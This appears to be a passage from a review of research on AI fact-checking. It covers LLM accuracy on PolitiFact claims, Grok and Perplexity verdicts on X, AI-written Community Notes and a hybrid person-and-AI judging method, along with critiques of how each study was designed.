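In the Althea experiment, as in the smaller study, AI help worked immediately but did not teach people to judge new claims. The benefit for the original claims also partly faded. Among people who returned after ten days, accuracy on those claims had fallen from about 85% to 58% in the two groups that used Althea, and from 58% to 49% in the control group.

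Churina and colleagues found no sign that using AI had made people worse, since both groups that used it did about as well on new claims as the control group. Rani and colleagues found a clear decline, but it appeared minutes after people had used a chatbot, in the third of three sessions, whereas Althea's users had one session and a ten-day break. The two findings therefore don't quite contradict each other. The larger Althea experiment also doesn't rule out a small lasting loss, because the reported test statistics imply that the guided group could have lost up to about 10 points relative to the control group.

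The people who searched for themselves did best on new claims, which Churina and colleagues take as a sign that practice without AI builds more lasting skill. That is plausible, but the comparison does not test it fairly. The researchers did not assign people to this group at random alongside the other three. Only 46% of the group returned for the second session, compared with 67% to 75% of the others, and those who did may have been more capable or motivated. The researchers report that the group's lead remains after a worst-case adjustment for dropouts. The group's instructions also allowed any website or tool in the first session, so some people may have asked a chatbot.

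## AI fact-checking in use: accuracy, missing "true" verdicts and better designs

If people follow a chatbot's verdicts whether they are right or wrong, the accuracy of those verdicts matters a great deal. Accuracy varies with the claim, and especially with whether a professional has already checked it.

### Fifteen models on PolitiFact's claims

The team behind the ChatGPT experiment measured accuracy again in *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking* (DeVerna, Yan and colleagues, November 2025). They tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google, Meta and DeepSeek on 6,137 PolitiFact claims from 2007 to 2024. For each claim, the model had to pick PolitiFact's exact rating out of six or answer "Not enough information".

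They scored the models by macro F1, which runs from 0 to 1. It combines two measures for each rating. Precision is how often PolitiFact agrees when the model gives that rating, and recall is how many of PolitiFact's uses of the rating the model finds:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The best system was right practically every time it rated a claim "Pants on Fire", but it found only 64% of the claims with that rating. Its F1 for "Pants on Fire" was 2 × 1 × 0.64 / 1.64 = 0.78. Macro F1 is the average of the F1 scores for the six ratings, so a rare rating counts as much as a common one. Picking ratings at random would give a macro F1 of about 0.16 on these claims.

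The nine standard models scored between 0.14 and 0.32 without help, and the two smallest did no better than chance. But the test is harsh, because calling a "Pants on Fire" claim merely "False" counts as an error, just as calling it "True" does. So the scores do not mean that these models would usually mislead someone who only wants to know whether a claim is true or false.

Reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering, did little better. Three of the four beat a comparable standard model, by an average of 0.06, and the fourth did slightly worse. Web search helped OpenAI's models a lot and Google's not at all, as the macro F1 scores show:

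| Model | No help | Web search | PolitiFact summaries | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.26 | 0.76 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.23 | 0.57 | 0.89 | 0.81 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.32 | 0.27 | 0.88 | 0.87 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 0.29 | 0.25 | 0.88 | 0.88 |

The links in the answers suggest that search helped most when it led the model to PolitiFact's own article on the claim. GPT-4o with search linked to that article in 46% of its answers, while the Gemini models hardly ever linked to anything.

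### Claims that nobody has checked yet

The PolitiFact summaries produced the largest gains. DeVerna and colleagues had an older model, GPT-3.5, summarise 24,451 PolitiFact articles. In the main comparison, they gave each model the six summaries most similar to the claim. The score of o3-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model, rose from 0.27 to 0.90, and the average increase across all models and settings was 233%. They conclude that these models are limited by access to the right information rather than by how they reason about it.

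The evidence does not support that much. Every summary ended with PolitiFact's verdict, and for 98% of the claims, one of the six summaries came from PolitiFact's article on that claim. For those claims, the model was given the answer and only needed to recognise it. This is a useful skill, because false claims often recur after being debunked, but the test provides very little evidence of how a model would judge a new claim. To test that, the researchers could have removed the verdicts, or left out the matching article and supplied only related ones.

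DeVerna and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test breaking news, ChatGPT's weak point in 2023. The closest thing to new claims in their test were the few for which the system failed to retrieve the relevant article. By the researchers' standard, the models should have answered "Not enough information" in these cases, but they were poor at recognising them.

A library of fact-checks would also help least with true stories. PolitiFact rated only 10% of the claims in the test "True", and fact-checkers seldom write about ordinary accurate news reports. Yet in the ChatGPT experiment, nearly all the benefit of accurate human fact-checks came from such reports.

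All 15 models are now out of date. Newer chatbots with web search can do much better, as the one tested by He and colleagues did, but professionals had already checked many of the headlines in that test too. In August 2026, Full Fact tried to separate stories that had already been checked from those that hadn't, by questioning chatbots about false stories before and after it published its own fact-checks. In one answer about Sadiq Khan, the mayor of London, a chatbot cited fake news articles of the kind that Full Fact often debunks.

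After Full Fact published its fact-check of AI-generated images of Earth, it asked the chatbots about them again. Grok and one Gemini model used the article to answer correctly, but two other Gemini models still got it wrong. The test used stories Full Fact was already debunking, so it can't give an error rate for ordinary questions. But it shows that chatbots can still answer wrongly when the correct answer is on the web, if they fail to find it or rely on a worse source.

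### How people use Grok and Perplexity on X

People on X ask for a fact-check by tagging a chatbot in a reply to a post, and the chatbot answers publicly, usually within about a minute. According to Indicator, a publication about online deception, "is this true?" was the most common message to Grok in its first six months on the site.

The estimated number of requests has changed as Renault and colleagues revised their study. Indicator reported almost 1.4 million requests to Grok and Perplexity, and the figure in a later version was 1.67 million. The figure in the September 2026 version is 1,555,275 English-language requests between February and September 2025, according to Wack and Warren (2026) in *Fact-check?*. Republicans were more likely to ask Grok, and Democrats were more likely to ask Perplexity.

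Fact-checking still accounts for a minority of chatbot use. In an earlier version of their paper, Renault and colleagues put it at 7.6% of all interactions with the two chatbots. Bobek, Demirel and Pröllochs (2026) classified 17.8% of 169,137 exchanges with Grok as requests for verification in *Asking Grok*. Their share may be higher because they used a different definition and included all languages. About 77% of the users in their sample tagged Grok only once, and few people saw its replies.

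To measure accuracy, Renault and colleagues hired three professional fact-checkers to rate posts as true, false or uncertain. In the latest version of their paper, with 188 posts, Grok agreed with a fact-checker 57.9% of the time, and the fact-checkers agreed with each other 59.3% of the time. The gap was much larger in an earlier version with 100 posts (54.5% against 64.0%).

So Grok now looks about as good as a professional by this measure, but the measure is weak. If professionals agree on only 59% of posts, many of the posts have no obvious verdict. Fact-checkers with equal agreement rates can also make different kinds of mistakes. Two professionals might mostly differ over whether a post is false or uncertain, while a chatbot that agrees with them just as often might sometimes call a false post true. In the earlier version, Grok and Perplexity gave opposite verdicts, one true and one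 false, on 13.6% of the posts that both had rated, so at least one of them was badly wrong on each of those posts.

### Who confirms that a post is true?

ChatGPT's most damaging weakness in 2023 was that it rarely confirmed true headlines. Grok gives "true" verdicts much more readily. Wack and Warren collected requests such as "is this true" from January and February 2026 and found Grok's answers for 24,439 posts. Grok called 40.0% of the posts true, 37.9% false and 20.0% mixed, and gave no verdict on the rest.

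Counted the same way, ChatGPT confirmed 3 of its 40 headlines in 2023, or 7.5%. The difference is large, but the samples were not alike. Half of the 40 headlines were true by design, whereas X users chose the posts they asked Grok about, and nobody knows how many of those were true.

Grok's verdicts are not a reliable guide to that either. Wack and Warren had Perplexity's model judge a sample of 600 requests. Where Perplexity reached a clear verdict, it agreed with 84% of Grok's "true" verdicts and 80% of its "false" ones. The two systems may share some errors, in which case these figures overstate Grok's accuracy. Perplexity also judged 60% of the posts that Grok had called mixed to be accurate. If Perplexity was right, Grok still gives uncertain answers about many true posts, as ChatGPT did.

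X's other fact-checking system, Community Notes, doesn't confirm posts. Users write short notes about posts, and X displays a note under the post if other users who usually disagree with each other rate it helpful. The writer must classify the post as either "potentially misleading" or "not misleading". Under X's rules, only "potentially misleading" notes can appear publicly, however highly users rate the others.

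Contributors wrote 2,981 notes saying that a post was not misleading, which made up 27% of all the notes on the 29,294 posts in Wack and Warren's main sample. X displayed none of these notes, although 60.6% of the ratings they received were "Helpful", compared with 50.0% for notes that called a post misleading.

X stopped giving confirming notes a status in 2022, explaining that people often rated them unhelpful because the post did not need a note. Using the public data, Wack and Warren found that raters gave this reason in 11% of "Not Helpful" ratings of confirming notes in 2022, compared with 49% for critical notes. If the complaint justified hiding notes, it would apply more strongly to critical notes, which X displays. X has since said that it plans to let confirming notes earn the "Helpful" status, but they still could not in October 2026.

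Caution about publicly confirming posts is reasonable, because a post can be accurate and still give a false impression, which a confirmation might make worse. Among the displayed notes on posts that Grok had called true, 37% objected to the framing, missing context or something similar without disputing the central claim. Wack and Warren therefore propose testing whether confirmations help people believe accurate posts without also making them trust misleading ones.

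Professional fact-checkers also give few "true" verdicts. In a collection of about 118,000 claims checked by 39 organisations, only 8% were rated "true". Fact-checkers choose which claims to check, and false ones seem more urgent. But someone who asks whether a post is true needs an answer either way, and if it is true, they are currently most likely to get confirmation from a chatbot.

Critical notes are scarce too. Only 3.3% of the posts that people asked Grok about had a displayed note, and half of those notes first appeared more than 7 hours after the first request to Grok, which typically answered in 59 seconds.

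### AI-written Community Notes

Since September 2025, X has let outside developers run AI systems that write Community Notes, while people still decide which notes to display. In *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, Li and Bakker (2026) tested one such system on the live site from November 2025 to January 2026. The system used Grok 4 Fast to search the web and X for evidence, and GPT-5 mini to decide whether a post needed a note and to write it. The system published 1,614 notes, which the researchers compared with 1,332 notes that people had written on the same posts.

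Raters preferred the AI's notes. Those in the political centre scored them about 10 points higher on a 100-point helpfulness scale. The advantage was smaller among raters with stronger political leanings, especially on the right. Raters more often said the AI's notes had good sources, and less often called them biased or argumentative.

Yet X displayed only 13.1% of the AI's notes, against 18.0% of the human ones. Li and Bakker attribute this largely to timing. Their system could write about a post only after enough users had flagged it, so on posts with both kinds of note, the human note usually came first. Later notes get fewer ratings, and X's formula gives lower scores to notes with few ratings. When the researchers recalculated the scores using only people who had rated every note on a post, the AI's notes scored slightly higher, but the number that would qualify for display did not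 differ significantly.

The AI also wrote more notes that people thought unnecessary. When people found fault with a note, they called it unnecessary in 37% of ratings if the AI had written it and 26% if a human had. The AI had often taken a joke or an opinion literally, much as ChatGPT did with the headline about suing the Founding Fathers.

None of this measures accuracy directly, since a note can be well sourced and neutral in tone but still wrong. The best evidence on accuracy comes from raters who found fault with a note. They called the AI's notes incorrect 24% of the time and human ones 23% of the time, which is not a significant difference. But these raters were ordinary users, who may not have checked the facts.

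AI-written notes have since become a large part of the system. *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026) describes the AI writer that X's team runs. In June 2026, this writer wrote 41% of all proposed notes and 52% of those that X displayed. It has also overcome the timing problem. On posts where it and another writer both proposed notes, it proposed one first 60% of the time, not counting notes it later deleted.

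Miller and colleagues trained parts of this system on notes that people had found helpful, and it deletes its own notes when early ratings suggest that they will fail. Deleting these notes saves volunteers' time, but both practices favor notes that raters approve of, and approval is only as reliable as the raters' judgment. If people across the political spectrum share a mistaken belief, a correct note about it might be deleted.

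The display rule also limits what readers learn from these systems. When X's AI writer concludes that a post is not misleading, it can decline to write a note. Li and Bakker's system declined to write notes for 29% of the posts it retrieved, for roughly this reason. People reading such a post don't find out that others doubted it and that the AI checked it and found nothing that needed correcting.

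### Letting people and AI judge separately

All of these systems show people the AI's answer and leave them to decide whether to believe it. In *Beyond AI advice*, Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) studied an alternative they call the hybrid confirmation tree. A person and an AI judge a headline separately. If they agree, their verdict stands; if not, a second person, who has not seen the AI's answer either, breaks the tie.

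Let pH be the probability that a person is right and pAI the probability that the AI is right. If both people are equally accurate and everyone's errors are independent, the method is right with probability

pH × pAI + pH × (1 − pAI) × pH + (1 − pH) × pAI × pH

The first term covers cases where the first person and the AI are both right. The second term covers cases where the AI is wrong and the second person sides with the first person. The third term covers cases where the first person is wrong and the second person sides with the AI.

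Suppose people are right 65% of the time. With an AI that is right 90% of the time, the method is right 83% of the time (0.585 + 0.042 + 0.205). With an AI that is right 52% of the time, the method is right 66% of the time (0.338 + 0.203 + 0.118), hardly better than one person alone.

Under these assumptions, the method beats a single person only if the AI is right more than half the time. But the AI with 90% accuracy would be more accurate alone than with two people, when accuracy is 83%. If people are right 65% of the time, any AI that is right more than about 78% of the time is more accurate alone.

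Berger and colleagues tested the method by recombining judgments from ten existing datasets, on topics from skin cancer to fake hotel reviews. It was more accurate in all ten than showing people the AI's advice, by 4.5 percentage points overall. The main reason is that when the AI was right and people disagreed with it, they switched to its answer only 34% of the time, whereas an independent tiebreaker chose that answer 71% of the time. The method did worse than advice when the AI was wrong, but the AI was right 77% of the time across the datasets.

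One of the ten datasets came from the 2023 ChatGPT experiment, where the AI was right only 52% of the time. On that dataset, the method beat showing people ChatGPT's fact-checks by 3.0 points. The 95% interval ran from −4.2 to 9.9, so the data are consistent with a moderate loss as well as a large gain. The method used an average of 1.48 people per headline, so almost half of the headlines needed a second person.

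Most of those 3 points probably come from hiding ChatGPT's answers. Its fact-checks had lowered discernment by 4.5 points, which equals about 2.3 points of accuracy when half the headlines are true, and hiding them would recover that loss. This leaves less than one point for the voting itself, about what the formula predicts for an AI that is right 52% of the time.

Berger and colleagues also counted ChatGPT's "unsure" answers as wrong, treating them as votes for "false" on true headlines and "true" on false ones. A working system couldn't do this without already knowing which headlines were true, so it would need another rule, such as asking a second person whenever the AI is unsure. ChatGPT was unsure about 15 of the 40 headlines, so the choice of rule could easily change the result.

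The method suits a newsroom or a moderation team better than someone scrolling alone, who has no second person to ask. Community Notes has many raters, but they see the AI's note before they judge it, so their judgments are not independent of the AI. X could ask some raters whether a post is true before showing them the note.
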